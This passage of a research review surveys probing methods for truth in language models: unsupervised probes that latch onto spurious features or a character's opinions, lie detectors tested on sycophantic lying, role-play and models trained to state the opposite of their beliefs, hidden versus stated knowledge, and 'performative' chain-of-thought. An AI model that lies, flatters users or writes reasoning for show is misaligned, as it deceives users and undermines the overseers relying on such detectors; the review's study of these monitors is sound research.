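They tested six models on ten collections, which included film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. Without the one model that had been trained on most of the collections, the method averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. A probe trained only on whether Amazon reviews were positive or negative also transferred to other collections, averaging 71.8%. This is impressive for a method that uses no labels, and it seemed to support the claim that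 few features other than truth would satisfy the two conditions.

### Other features that fit the loss

The first and last rows of the table have the same loss, which is a serious problem. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can achieve zero loss with any division of the questions into two groups. For example, a probe could give *p*⁺ = 1 and *p*⁻ = 0 to every question with an even number of letters, and the reverse to every other question. Both terms of the loss would then be zero for every question, even though the probe's answers depend only on the letter count.

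Their second proof covers probes that are not fully certain. After a small correction to the loss, it shows how to turn any probe into one that gives any chosen set of answers and has exactly the same loss. Neither proof shows that training would find such a probe, or that a weighted sum of hidden-state numbers could express it. Burns and colleagues could reply that truth is easier to find than the alternatives.

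Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding an unrelated word to prompts containing film reviews, "Banana" to a random half and "Shed" to the rest. They applied the method to Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. The probes predicted whether a review was positive with high accuracy when the prompts had no added words, but accuracy fell to 50% when the words were included. Many of the probes had learned to detect "Banana" and "Shed" instead, some of them perfectly, though this depended on the random starting weights.

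Real data seldom contain anything that obvious, so the next experiment added a randomly chosen opinion to each review, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. For a model trained to follow instructions, the prompt had to repeat her opinion several times to produce such a clear result. Farquhar and colleagues admit that, rather than her opinion, the probes may have detected whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matched the word at the end of the prompt.

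In a third experiment, Alice never stated her opinion of the text. The prompt's examples showed that she disliked capitalism and gave wrong answers whenever a text was about a company. On new texts about companies, almost half of the probes gave the answer Alice would have given, though they were accurate on other topics. This is close to the human simulator in the diamond story, except that no one trained the model to please a questioner. Models have to represent other people's beliefs to predict what those people will write, and those beliefs are roughly as consistent as the truth.

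The logical conditions may not explain the method's original success. Burns and colleagues also tested a version without them, which takes the difference between each pair of hidden states and finds the direction in which these differences vary most. It averaged 70.1% accuracy, compared with 71.2% for the original method. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods agree on individual questions more often than expected from their accuracies. Their success seems to come mostly from the contrast pairs, with either method picking up whatever feature is most prominent.

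*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to repair the method by grouping similar hidden states and normalising each group separately. If all the "Banana" prompts are in one group and all the "Shed" prompts are in another, this removes the average difference between them. It can't solve the problem of Alice, because a character's beliefs might not form a separate group, and if we already knew which beliefs to remove, we would have little need to search for the truth.

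Logistic regression with labels worked well throughout these experiments, so the hidden states still contained the sentiment of the reviews, but probes trained without labels failed to find it. However, people can't provide labels for questions they can't answer, and those questions were what made training without labels attractive.

### Transfer to new subjects and newer models

Researchers have since tested probes trained on labelled data much more widely, but they don't always mean the same thing by truth. Some try to detect whether a statement is true, some whether a model's own answer is correct, and some whether the model is lying. If a probe works for one of these, there may be no reason to expect it to work for another.

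*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) uses a separate probe for each collection of questions to predict whether answers are correct. The probes for three collections of general-knowledge questions worked on each other's questions. Most pairs of probes pointed in rather different directions, however, and a probe worked on another collection only when the two probes' directions were similar. The paper measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two probes' lists of weights, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. It counts anything below 0.5 as nearly a right angle, which is a loose standard. Two random lists of 4,096 weights would usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so probes with a cosine of 0.4 would have a good deal in common.

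TruthfulQA is a collection of questions that people often answer with a popular misconception. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes trained on it alone had AUCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other collections, which is close to guessing. Each of the others had a usable signal of its own, so the probes failed more because they had learned the wrong direction than because the signal was missing. TruthfulQA may be particularly poor training data for this purpose, because its wrong answers sound familiar, and familiar statements are usually true. Training on more than one collection raised Mistral-7B's results by 42 points on science questions and 33 on common-sense ones. The old GPT-2 models gained about five points at most.

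*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports better results with Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth worked well on the other four, but they failed to detect sycophantic lying, where a model tells users what they want to hear. A single probe trained on every kind of truth and lying in the study did well on all of them. This shows that one direction can cover all of those cases, but it is little evidence that the probe would detect a kind of lie not included in the study.

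The same study compares chat models with base models, which haven't had the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Probes generalized to sycophantic lying much better in the base models. The extra training appears to make the model represent sycophantic lying less like other kinds of falsehood. That would be a problem for anyone who wants to use a probe as a lie detector, because chat models are the ones people talk to.

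*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports that true and false statements become harder to separate as changes in presentation make the text less like the model's training data. The study may exaggerate this loss because the researchers chose the best layer using the original statements and kept it for the altered ones, so they would miss information that had moved to another layer.

Role-play is even harder for probes. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 answers from three models playing characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a conspiracy theorist. They tested eight probes from earlier work, and many failed, especially when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same character. Comparing answers from the same character is important because if the false answers come from the conspiracy theorist and the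 true ones from an ordinary assistant, a probe can score well by detecting the conspiracy theorist rather than falsehood.

Scale alone may not make probes reliable. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four lie detectors on 31 open models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters: two probes, a classifier based on output probabilities, and a judge that reads the chain of thought. When a prompt told the models to lie, all four worked better on more capable models. On models trained to state the opposite of what they believed, all but the judge did much worse. The judge still worked well, partly because Cooney had also used the chain of thought to verify what those models believed. He concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about a model's beliefs.

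A probe trained on statements labelled true or false can now work on a subject it wasn't trained on when both sets of statements are plain and factual, and this seems to be easier with newer models. There is much weaker evidence that a probe still works when the reason for the falsehood changes, for example from a mistake to a lie or to playing a role.

### Decodable and used

A probe that passes all of these tests shows that truth is decodable, meaning that a simple formula can extract it from the hidden state. The model's later layers may still not use it. For example, a hidden state might contain only two numbers, the first representing whether a statement sounds familiar and the second whether it is true. If the next layer uses only the first number, a probe on the second could be right every time, but changing the second would not affect the model's answer.

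There is some reason to expect models to use such a signal. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny one-layer model on artificial text in which true statements appeared alongside true ones and false alongside false. The model quickly memorised individual facts. Much later, it began to separate true from false statements along a single direction. This made it better at predicting the text that followed, because one false statement made another more likely. The paper also reports supporting evidence from ordinary language models.

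A model could use its truth direction to judge what sort of text it is continuing, and then write more falsehoods because they fit that sort of text. People looking for honest answers have a different use in mind. If models do use the direction this way, it isn't surprising that role-play confuses probes.

Finding out whether a model uses a feature requires an intervention, and Herrmann and Levinstein explain why such interventions are harder to interpret for truth than for grammar. If an experimenter changes the representation of "People" from plural to singular, the model should become more likely to continue with "is" than with "are". Changing a belief has no such obvious effect, because a model that tries to inform and a model that tries to mislead would both benefit from tracking the truth, yet would write different things. In general, one can predict only that a false belief should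 make a model worse at whatever it is doing. For example, if the experimenter pushes "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, the model might advise someone going out in the rain to take a newspaper.

### Four standards for calling it a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards that an internal state should meet to count as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree. Herrmann and Levinstein don't assume that any language model meets all four, and they think that talk of a model's beliefs wouldn't be very helpful if none does.

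Accuracy means that the probe's readings are mostly true on questions where the model ought to know the answer. Herrmann and Levinstein defend this requirement by comparing it to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, where one has to start by assuming that the speaker is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining. Current probes do well here, judging by the 94% for simple statements. But researchers can check accuracy only on settled questions, not on claims such as "humans have free will" or "Keynesian economics is broadly correct", where a model's view would be more interesting.

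A probe's readings should also be coherent. If it gives a statement a high probability of being true, it should give the negation a low one, and rewording the statement shouldn't change the result. Its reading for a combined statement, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author", should be consistent with its readings for the parts. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) applies a similar standard by putting an affirmed or negated premise before a statement, and argues that a probe with incoherent readings hasn't revealed a belief. Current probes partly meet this standard. They handle negation much better than they did in 2023, at least in the right layers, but still have trouble with unfamiliar wording. Coherence alone can't show that a probe has found a belief of the model's, since Alice's opinions are coherent too.

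Uniformity means that the same way of reading the hidden state works across subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein say that a direction that flips from one subject to another counts as a different code, even if it works perfectly within each subject. By this standard, most current probes fail outside plain factual statements. But the standard depends on the tools available. Marks and Tegmark found that probes work better at later layers for more complicated sentences. If researchers could predict from a sentence which layer to read for its truth value, a rule that used different layers for different sentences could still be uniform. Probes trained on many kinds of truth at once are a step towards this, but a fair test would use kinds of statement left out of the training.

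The use standard requires the model to rely on the state, in a way that suits a belief, when it decides what to write. Even a perfect probe score is not evidence of this. Herrmann and Levinstein cite an experiment by Marks and Tegmark, who altered supposed truth directions and checked whether the model's true-or-false judgments got worse. They consider worse judgments evidence of use, but only for the task in question, and say that nobody yet has comprehensive tests across different tasks. Current probes have done less to meet this standard than the other three.

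## Answers, output probabilities and hidden states compared on the same questions

Latent knowledge is by definition knowledge that a model's answers leave out, so researchers have to score the answers and the hidden states on the same questions. A probe that reads the truth from hidden states 90% of the time reveals nothing new if the model's answers are also right 90% of the time. Researchers also need to score the output probabilities, which the model computes from its hidden states and uses to choose its answers. Most studies that do this find that probes can be more accurate than answers, but their results differ widely on how often, by how much and why.

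### Answers and probes in 2023

By 2023, several groups had found probes that were slightly more accurate than the models' own answers, and some had compared the difference to human deception. Liu and colleagues compared probes and answers on individual questions. They used GPT2-XL and GPT-J with three datasets: BoolQ (yes-or-no questions from web searches), SciQ (science exam questions, cut down to one right and one wrong answer) and CREAK (true and false claims written by crowdworkers).

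"Cognitive Dissonance: Why Do Language Model Outputs Disagree with Internal Representations of Truthfulness?" divides disagreements between a model's answers and a probe of its hidden states into confabulation, deception and heterogeneity. In confabulation, the model is confident of a wrong answer and the probe is unsure. In deception, the model is confident of a wrong answer and the probe is confident of the right one. In heterogeneity, the model does better on some questions and the probe does better on others.

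These are the accuracies for GPT-J, in percent. The last column takes a weighted average of the model's probability and the probe's.

| Questions | Model's answer | Probe | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 61.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| SciQ | 84.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| CREAK | 50.4 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

On BoolQ and SciQ, the model's answer and the probe rarely contradicted each other with confidence, and the answer was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. CREAK had a fair number of "deception" cases, but also many cases in which the probe was wrong. Liu and colleagues attribute most of the probes' advantage to better calibration, because GPT-J's own probabilities predicted its accuracy poorly on BoolQ and CREAK.

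Even the "deception" cases aren't evidence of lying. A liar has some idea of what the listener believes and chooses words to change it, and the researchers didn't think these models had that kind of understanding. On SciQ, adding the model's own probabilities also raised the probe's accuracy by almost two points, so the output contained correct information that the probe had missed. This counts against the idea that the probe detects a truth missing from the output.

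GPT-J's 50.4% on CREAK is about what a model would score by always giving the same answer. Liu and colleagues used only one prompt format and suspected that a better one would have changed the results, especially on CREAK.

To test how much the probe gained from its labelled examples, they also retrained GPT2-XL itself on true question-and-answer pairs. The retrained model's answers beat the probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, while the probe stayed 1.7 points ahead on BoolQ. A probe's lead over the original model's answers can therefore disappear once the model is trained on such pairs. Because retraining changes the parameters, this result doesn't show what the original model knew.

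### Ranking the candidate answers

A probe can do well on a mixed list of statements without having the right answer to any question. Someone may know that Sydney isn't the capital of Australia and still have no idea what is. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, therefore compared only answers to the same question. They define knowledge relative to a way of scoring answers:

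*K* = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer).

A tie counts as a failure. When *K* is 1, every correct answer, however phrased, outscores every wrong one, and the researchers call this full knowledge. *K* resembles the AUC, but they calculate it separately for each question and then average the results. This removes a problem that affected many earlier probes. A probe that only detects easy questions can have a high AUC over a whole collection, but it can't distinguish between two answers to the same question.

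External scores use only the probabilities that the model outputs. Gekhman and colleagues tried three: the probability that the model writes the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True), which comes from asking the model to judge a proposed answer. Their internal score came from a linear probe on the hidden state for the question and answer together. They say a model has hidden knowledge if some internal score gives a clearly higher average *K* than every external score.

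One of their real examples is "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. These are the scores from Gemma-2-9B.

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
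| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| ***K*** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Two correct answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. When the answers are ranked by the model's probability of writing them, "Volvo" ranks above every wrong answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" ranks above none, which gives 3/8. By P(True), "Volvo Buses" ranks above three wrong answers and ties with "BMW Group", while "Volvo" ranks above two. The probe orders all eight pairs correctly. However, the highest probability it gives any answer is only 0.465, which is below 0.5, so it would reject all six if used as a simple true-or-false detector. *K* does not reflect this because it depends only on the order.

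The full experiment tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions each. The questions came from EntityQuestions and belonged to the four hard-to-guess types that Gekhman later used to study reasoning. For each question, the researchers collected the model's default answer and 1,000 random samples. The correct answer was missing from these for 64% of questions, so the researchers added it from the database. A larger model from another family marked the answers, and the researchers checked 1,080 of its marks by hand.

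They trained the probe on 2,000 other questions, mostly ones the model could answer. From each, they used the model's correct default answer and a wrong answer sampled from the same model. If the right and wrong answers had come from different questions, the probe might have learned to recognise which questions the model could answer, instead of which answers were correct.

The probe had a higher average *K* than the best external score in all 12 combinations of model and question type. The average relative gap was 40%, with 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For example, a rise in *K* from 0.60 to 0.84 would be a 40% gap. The 40% average doesn't mean that the models know 40% more facts than they state.

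P(True) was the best external score every time, and Llama's gap was small mainly because its P(True) scores were good. A model can therefore be better at checking an answer than at producing it. *RankAlign* (2025) measures this difference by comparing how a model completes "A poodle is a kind of" with how it answers "Is it true that a poodle is a mammal?" But models can also fail at checking, and *The Future of Facts* (2026) counts accepting a wrong answer that a user proposes as a failure of verification.

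### Correct answers that never came up

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. When Gekhman and colleagues added the correct answer to these lists, the probe scored it above every wrong answer in 9% of all questions. The figure was 7.2% when they counted only cases where the model gave the correct answer a probability below 1%.

The researchers compare this, their most surprising result, to having a word on the tip of the tongue. Luck is unlikely to explain it, because random scores would rank the correct answer above 100 different wrong answers only about 1% of the time.

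A more serious worry is that the wrong answers on these lists were the model's own random samples, while the correct one was a tidy name from a database. In training, the probe had learned to rank a default answer that matched the database name exactly above a wrong answer sampled with high randomness, so it could partly have learned to recognize tidy names. A useful control would add a wrong name from the same database, such as another bus maker, and count how often the probe ranks it first.

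Even if the 9% is entirely genuine, it is hard to use. The models' default answers were right 21.2% of the time on average, and choosing the answer the probe scored highest among the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%. Adding the correct answer to the samples raised it to 32.0%, but that requires already knowing the correct answer.

### A model that answered YES 1,200 times

Villuri and colleagues gave models a task with one-word answers, so that the wording of an answer could not reveal whether it was right. Each model read premises and judged whether a conclusion followed from them. The 600 valid conclusions came from 30 logical structures, each written in 20 subject areas. Each of the 600 invalid conclusions differed from a valid one by one change of meaning.

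Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to all 1,200 questions, so it scored exactly 50%. But its logit margin ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUC of 0.887, and a probe reached 0.964. The researchers trained the probe on 29 of the 30 structures and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each structure.

The margins averaged 4.6 standard deviations above zero, and none was negative. The decision threshold therefore caused most of the loss in accuracy. When Villuri and colleagues fitted a new threshold, again on 29 structures at a time, accuracy rose to 81%. They also reached 81% without any labels by placing the threshold at the median margin, which works because half of the conclusions were valid.

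Better questioning could fix the problem too. Four worked examples in the prompt moved the average margin almost exactly to zero and raised accuracy to about 82%. The examples hardly improved the ranking (the AUC went from 0.880 to 0.893 on the structures used in this comparison), so they mostly shifted the threshold. When the model could reason for up to 2,048 tokens before answering, it scored 90.2%, about the same as the 89.8% the probe achieved from the hidden states of the model that always answered YES.

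The pattern extends beyond this one model. Villuri and colleagues tested five models with different phrasings, answer words and orders of the options. Across 90 combinations, accuracy tended to be lower when the average margin was further from zero (rank correlation −0.93). The bias towards YES doesn't seem to come from training models to please people, because the version of Qwen3-0.6B without that training was also biased.

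Changing the threshold can't fix every error. When the prompt used the arbitrary letters A and B instead of meaningful answers, the margin of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 had an AUC of 0.03 in one arrangement. The model had apparently separated the valid conclusions from the invalid ones but assigned them the wrong letters.

The probe's score of 0.964 also overstates how much logical reasoning the small model did. Invalid conclusions often sound odd on their own, and a probe given the conclusion without the premises still scored 0.817. Invalid conclusions that swap who does what give better evidence, because they use the same words as the valid ones. On these, the probe scored 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with the right premises.

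### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

When a model's answers are no better than guessing, Villuri and colleagues diagnose miscalibration if the output-probability margin still ranks well, concealment if only the hidden-state probe does, and absence of knowledge if neither does.

A diagnostic like this is useful only if it sometimes gives a negative result. To test this, the researchers wrote a maze task in which an ant follows instructions such as "move 3 units left", and the model judges a statement about where the ant ends up. Every false position was the true end of some other path, so the position alone gave no clue to whether the statement was true. A probe given only the position scored exactly 0.500.

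Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six steps, the margin had an AUC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so the correct answer was barely detectable from either. On paths of two or three steps, the margin had an AUC of 0.587 and the probe 0.704.

The main conclusion, that most so-called hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities, holds less well for the short mazes. Guessing would score 0.5. On the logic task, the margin scored 0.387 above that and the probe 0.464, so the margin achieved 83% of the probe's gain over guessing. On the short mazes, the gains were 0.087 and 0.204, or only 43%. By that measure, more than half of what the probe found in the mazes was missing from the output probabilities. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the margin achieved 98% of the probe's gain on the logic task.

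The largest model gave neither YES nor NO in 113 of its 1,200 free answers. Its accuracy on these 1,200 answers was 84.8%, compared with 93.2% for the 4-billion-parameter model. Reading its margin with a fitted threshold raised its accuracy to 94.2%. An investigator who looked only at the written answers would have concluded that the larger model was worse at logic.

### Clues in the written answer

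Many studies of hidden knowledge let the model write an answer and then train a probe to predict whether that answer is correct. Villuri and colleagues also tried this, asking models to write the conclusions themselves, and compared the probe with a simple classifier that used ten visible features of the answer, such as its length, format and completeness.

When two strong language models marked the 4-billion-parameter model's answers, the visible features had an AUC of 0.947 on new material and the probe had 0.818. Under a more lenient marking rule, the AUCs were 0.970 and 0.837. The visible features did better because the tested models often failed by writing fragments or half a conclusion, and these errors can be seen without reading the hidden states.

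Poor marking can also produce a false result. When the researchers marked answers by matching keywords, 15.7% counted as correct, compared with 5.5% under the stricter marking. Keyword marks depend partly on how an answer looks, so a probe that detects appearance will seem to detect correctness, even on new material.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports the same problem in models that run their layers repeatedly. A probe was used to choose the best of four sampled answers. On 39 questions with both right and wrong answers, it chose a correct one 34 times, compared with 23 expected from random choice. But a rule based only on features such as length and whether the answer had a final line chose correctly 35 times. Most sets of four included an answer with no readable result, and avoiding it was often enough to choose correctly.

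In a second round, every question had four readable answers. The probe chose correctly on 27 of 32 questions, compared with about 21 expected by chance. So the hidden states contained something this obvious clue couldn't explain, though much less than the first round had suggested.

### Why the 2025 and 2026 results differ

It is tempting to apply the threshold explanation to the 2025 study as well, but it doesn't fit. Suppose a model adds the same amount *c* to the score *s* of every answer. A correct answer *a* still beats a wrong answer *b* exactly when it did before, because

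*s*(*a*) + *c* > *s*(*b*) + *c* whenever *s*(*a*) > *s*(*b*), and not otherwise.

A constant shift keeps every pair in the same order, so *K* stays the same. This also holds for P(True), since converting a margin into a probability preserves the order. The shift could lower *K* only indirectly, by pushing scores so close to 1 that rounding makes them equal. The tie between "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" may have arisen this way, but it affects only one pair in eight.

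*K* is unaffected even if the shift differs from question to question. Suppose the correct and incorrect answers to one question have margins of 5 and 4, and those to another have margins of 2 and 1. *K* is 1 for both questions, but the AUC for all four answers together is 3/4, because the incorrect answer with margin 4 ranks above the correct one with margin 2. Some of the difference between 0.887 and 0.964 in the 2026 study could therefore come from premises that raise the margin for any conclusion that follows them. A probe can learn to correct for this effect.

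A bias towards particular answers does change *K*. A model may favor "BMW" over "Volvo Buses" because BMW is better known, or because a longer name requires more tokens and each one lowers the probability of writing the whole. One way to correct for this is to subtract how likely the model finds each name without the question:

corrected score = log P(answer, given the question) − log P(answer alone).

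Villuri and colleagues recommend comparing probes with output scores that correct for such built-in preferences. This miscalibration may still explain part of the 2025 gap, though it should affect P(True) less, because the model doesn't have to write the name.

Model size can't explain the difference either. The 2025 study used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, about the size of the largest model in the 2026 study, whose margin nearly matched the probe. The difference also remains in relative terms. The probe's lead on the logic task was about 9% for the smallest model and less than 1% for the largest, both far below Gemma's 57%.

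The task probably matters more. The logic problems give the model everything it needs in the prompt, but naming the maker of a bus requires it to retrieve an obscure fact from its parameters. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2025) compared the accuracy of a linear probe with that of the model's own choice, and showed that the gap depends strongly on the task even when the models and method stay the same. The figures are percentage points in favor of the probe.

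| Questions | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Science and engineering exams (MMLU) | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| School science (ARC) | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| Medical research (PubMedQA) | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| School mathematics, answered without working (GSM8k) | +2.5 | +4.1 |
| Popular misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | +21.3 | +19.6 |
| Age stereotypes (BBQ) | +9.3 | +29.3 |

The stereotype questions look like another case of miscalibration. For about half of them, the correct answer is "undetermined" because the text doesn't say. Llama chose that option in only 13–27% of cases and the probe in 38–51%. Park and colleagues suggest that the model is biased toward definite answers. If so, a fixed bonus for "undetermined" might close much of the gap between Llama and the probe without the need for a probe.

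*The Confidence Manifold* reports similar differences for P(True). With Qwen2-7B, P(True) had AUCs of 0.93 to 0.95 on three ordinary collections of questions and statements, about as good as a method based on hidden states. On TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions, it scored 0.48, against 0.93 for the hidden states, because the model's output probabilities favor many of those misconceptions. However, a method trained on other TruthfulQA questions can learn what popular misconceptions tend to look like, and P(True) had no such training.

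Differences between the questions help explain why Park and colleagues found almost no gap on factual exams when Gekhman and colleagues found a large one on facts. The exams list the possible answers, so the model only has to choose one. They also seem to cover better-known material: Llama scored 85% on school science, whereas the models Gekhman and colleagues tested could answer only about a fifth of their questions. A probe has little to add when a model can already pick the right answer from a short list.

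Training could also explain some of the 2025 gap. The probe learned from 2,000 questions with known answers, while P(True) used a single untuned prompt with no worked examples. On the logic task, four examples hardly changed the margin's ranking, which suggests that examples alone might not close the gap, but this may not hold for obscure facts. The definition of hidden knowledge also requires the probe to beat every external score, and the 2025 study tested only three. Calderon and colleagues, working with Wikipedia text, have since found that richer prompts bring out many facts that models failed to give at first.

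### Baselines for a claim of hidden knowledge

Each of these comparisons tests a different ordinary explanation for a probe's success.

| Compare the probe with | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| The logit margin or P(True), with a fitted threshold | The output probabilities already contain the information |
| Output scores corrected for preferred answers | The model favors well-known or short names |
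| The model's answers after examples, reasoning or similar training | The probe wins only because it had labelled examples |
| A classifier that sees only the question | The probe detects which questions are hard |
| A classifier that sees only the answer's visible features | The probe detects length, format or unfinished answers |
| The same probe without the premises or the question | The probe detects statements that sound plausible |
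| A probe on another model's hidden states | The probe detects something that any similar model represents |

Not every claim needs all of these controls. A measure like *K* rules out question difficulty as an explanation because it compares answers to the same question. If a model can answer only YES or NO, the length and format of its answers can't explain the result either. But when researchers claim that a model knows in advance whether it will be right, question difficulty is the obvious alternative explanation. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), hidden states predicted correct answers only about 2 to 3 percentage points better than features of the prompt, and did 2.5 points worse within a group of obscure questions. These differences were no larger than the variation between parts of the test data.

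How to interpret a comparison with another model also depends on the claim. Two models' hidden states may both show that a conclusion is valid, and this doesn't make either model less knowledgeable. But if the claim is that a model has private knowledge of its own success, another model's hidden states shouldn't predict that success as well as its own do.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes to predict whether Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B would each answer a question correctly. For each model, one probe used its own hidden states and others used a different model's hidden states for the same question. On the full sets of questions, the model's own states gave no consistent advantage. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems, so a probe that accurately predicted one model's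 success would also be mostly right about another's.

The researchers therefore tested the same probes only on questions that one model answered correctly and the other didn't. Kadavath and colleagues had made a similar check in 2022. On factual questions, a model's own hidden states now predicted its success about 5% better in every comparison. In mathematics they still had no advantage.

This difference between subjects fits the idea that the larger gaps come from retrieving facts. The same parts of a mathematics problem can be difficult for two models, but whether a model has stored the name of a particular bus maker depends partly on chance in its training. Ashuach and colleagues also found that the advantage on factual questions emerged in the early to middle layers and grew in later ones, which is consistent with the model gradually retrieving the fact.

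## Whether the answer is present before the reasoning is written

When a model writes a chain of thought, investigators can read many hidden states before the final answer appears. If a probe finds the answer in one of the earliest states, the model held the answer before stating it, so the answer was temporarily latent knowledge. Some researchers go further and conclude that the model had already decided and wrote the reasoning for show.

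Suppose a model writes 40 sentences about a multiple-choice question and then answers B. A probe may be able to predict B after two sentences. The model may also have committed to B by then, meaning that it would answer B however it continued. And the other 38 sentences may only justify the choice without affecting it.

These are separate claims, though they are easy to confuse. An answer can be predictable before the model is committed to it. A waiter may predict a regular customer's order correctly nine times out of ten, but the customer can still read the menu and choose something else. Even when the answer is settled in advance, the model may need the reasoning to reach it. A model that is good at arithmetic will get 888 for 37 × 24 however it sets out the working, but it may get it wrong with no working at all.

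### Two ways to read an unfinished chain

Researchers record hidden states at many points as the model reasons, label each one with the model's final answer, and train a probe to predict that answer from the hidden state. Because the label is the model's own answer, right or wrong, a high score shows only that the hidden states can be used to predict what the model will say.

A probe that reads a single token can easily miss the answer, because most tokens in a long chain are about something else. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found that such probes did little better than chance. They used an attention probe instead, which combines the hidden states *h*₁ to *h*ₜ of all the tokens so far. The score for option B is

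score(B) = *a*₁(*w* · *h*₁) + … + *a*ₜ(*w* · *h*ₜ),

where *w* is a list of trained weights for option B. The numbers *a*₁ to *a*ₜ are positive, add up to 1 and depend on the hidden states, so the probe can learn to give most of the weight to the few tokens that carry the answer.

The other design is to stop the reasoning early. Researchers cut it off after some sentence and add words such as "Therefore, the final answer is" to see what the model can answer at that point. Each stopping point requires a separate run, and an interrupted model is in an unusual situation, so it may fall back on some default answer.

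Both designs must account for harder questions producing longer chains. David found that his probe seemed to get worse later in the reasoning, mainly because the chains for easy questions had already ended. Only 566 of his 1,500 chains were still running after 512 tokens. Measuring position as a percentage of each chain avoids this problem.

### Easy and hard exam questions

Boppana and colleagues applied both designs to two large open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). The questions, each with four options, came from MMLU-Redux, which covers 57 subjects and mainly requires recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science problems that take several steps. For comparison, they gave the same unfinished reasoning to another language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, which output the answer the reasoning had reached, or "N/A" if it couldn't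 determine one.

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the early-stopped answers were highly accurate from the start, and the outside reader reached similar accuracy later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started near chance and improved gradually.

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the model is confident of an answer but its text doesn't reveal this. They measured this by comparing how steeply the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy rose over each 5% of the reasoning. If the probe is right from the beginning, its accuracy has little room to rise, so the reader's curve is much steeper. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference in slope was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The two benchmarks differed less for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227.

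One MMLU-Redux question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe gave more than 90% to option B before DeepSeek-R1 had written anything. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's reading stayed the same. Another question asked what a line of code would print in Python 3. The probe first predicted the answer that is right for Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as the model considered the options. Stopping the model at that point would have produced the wrong answer. At step 38 the model began writing about the difference between the two versions, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same time.

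Whether a question is easy depends on the model too. Boppana and colleagues also tested smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. For the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy started near chance on the MMLU-Redux questions and rose sharply only in the second half of the reasoning.

This is good evidence that a probe can predict the answer to an easy question early. Calling the reasoning "performative" is harder to justify. The outside reader had almost nothing to read in the first few sentences and could reply "N/A", so a gap between the probe and the reader will appear on any question the model could have answered without reasoning. The model may also be checking an answer that is probably right, as people do in exams, and the Python question shows that checking sometimes helps.

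The researchers looked for signs of real deliberation by counting turning points, such as backtracking and sudden realizations. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. Those responses had 0.020 turning points per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. Their summary says that turning points occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's reading, but the responses with steadily high confidence still had turning points at a little under half the rate of the others. Turning points also did not consistently come before or after shifts in the probe's reading.

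The results of stopping early are more persuasive. Ending the reasoning once the probe's confidence reached 95%, and using the probe's prediction as the answer, kept 97% of DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on MMLU-Redux and saved 68% of the tokens. So for most of those questions, the later text wasn't needed to get the answer right.

### Before the first word of reasoning

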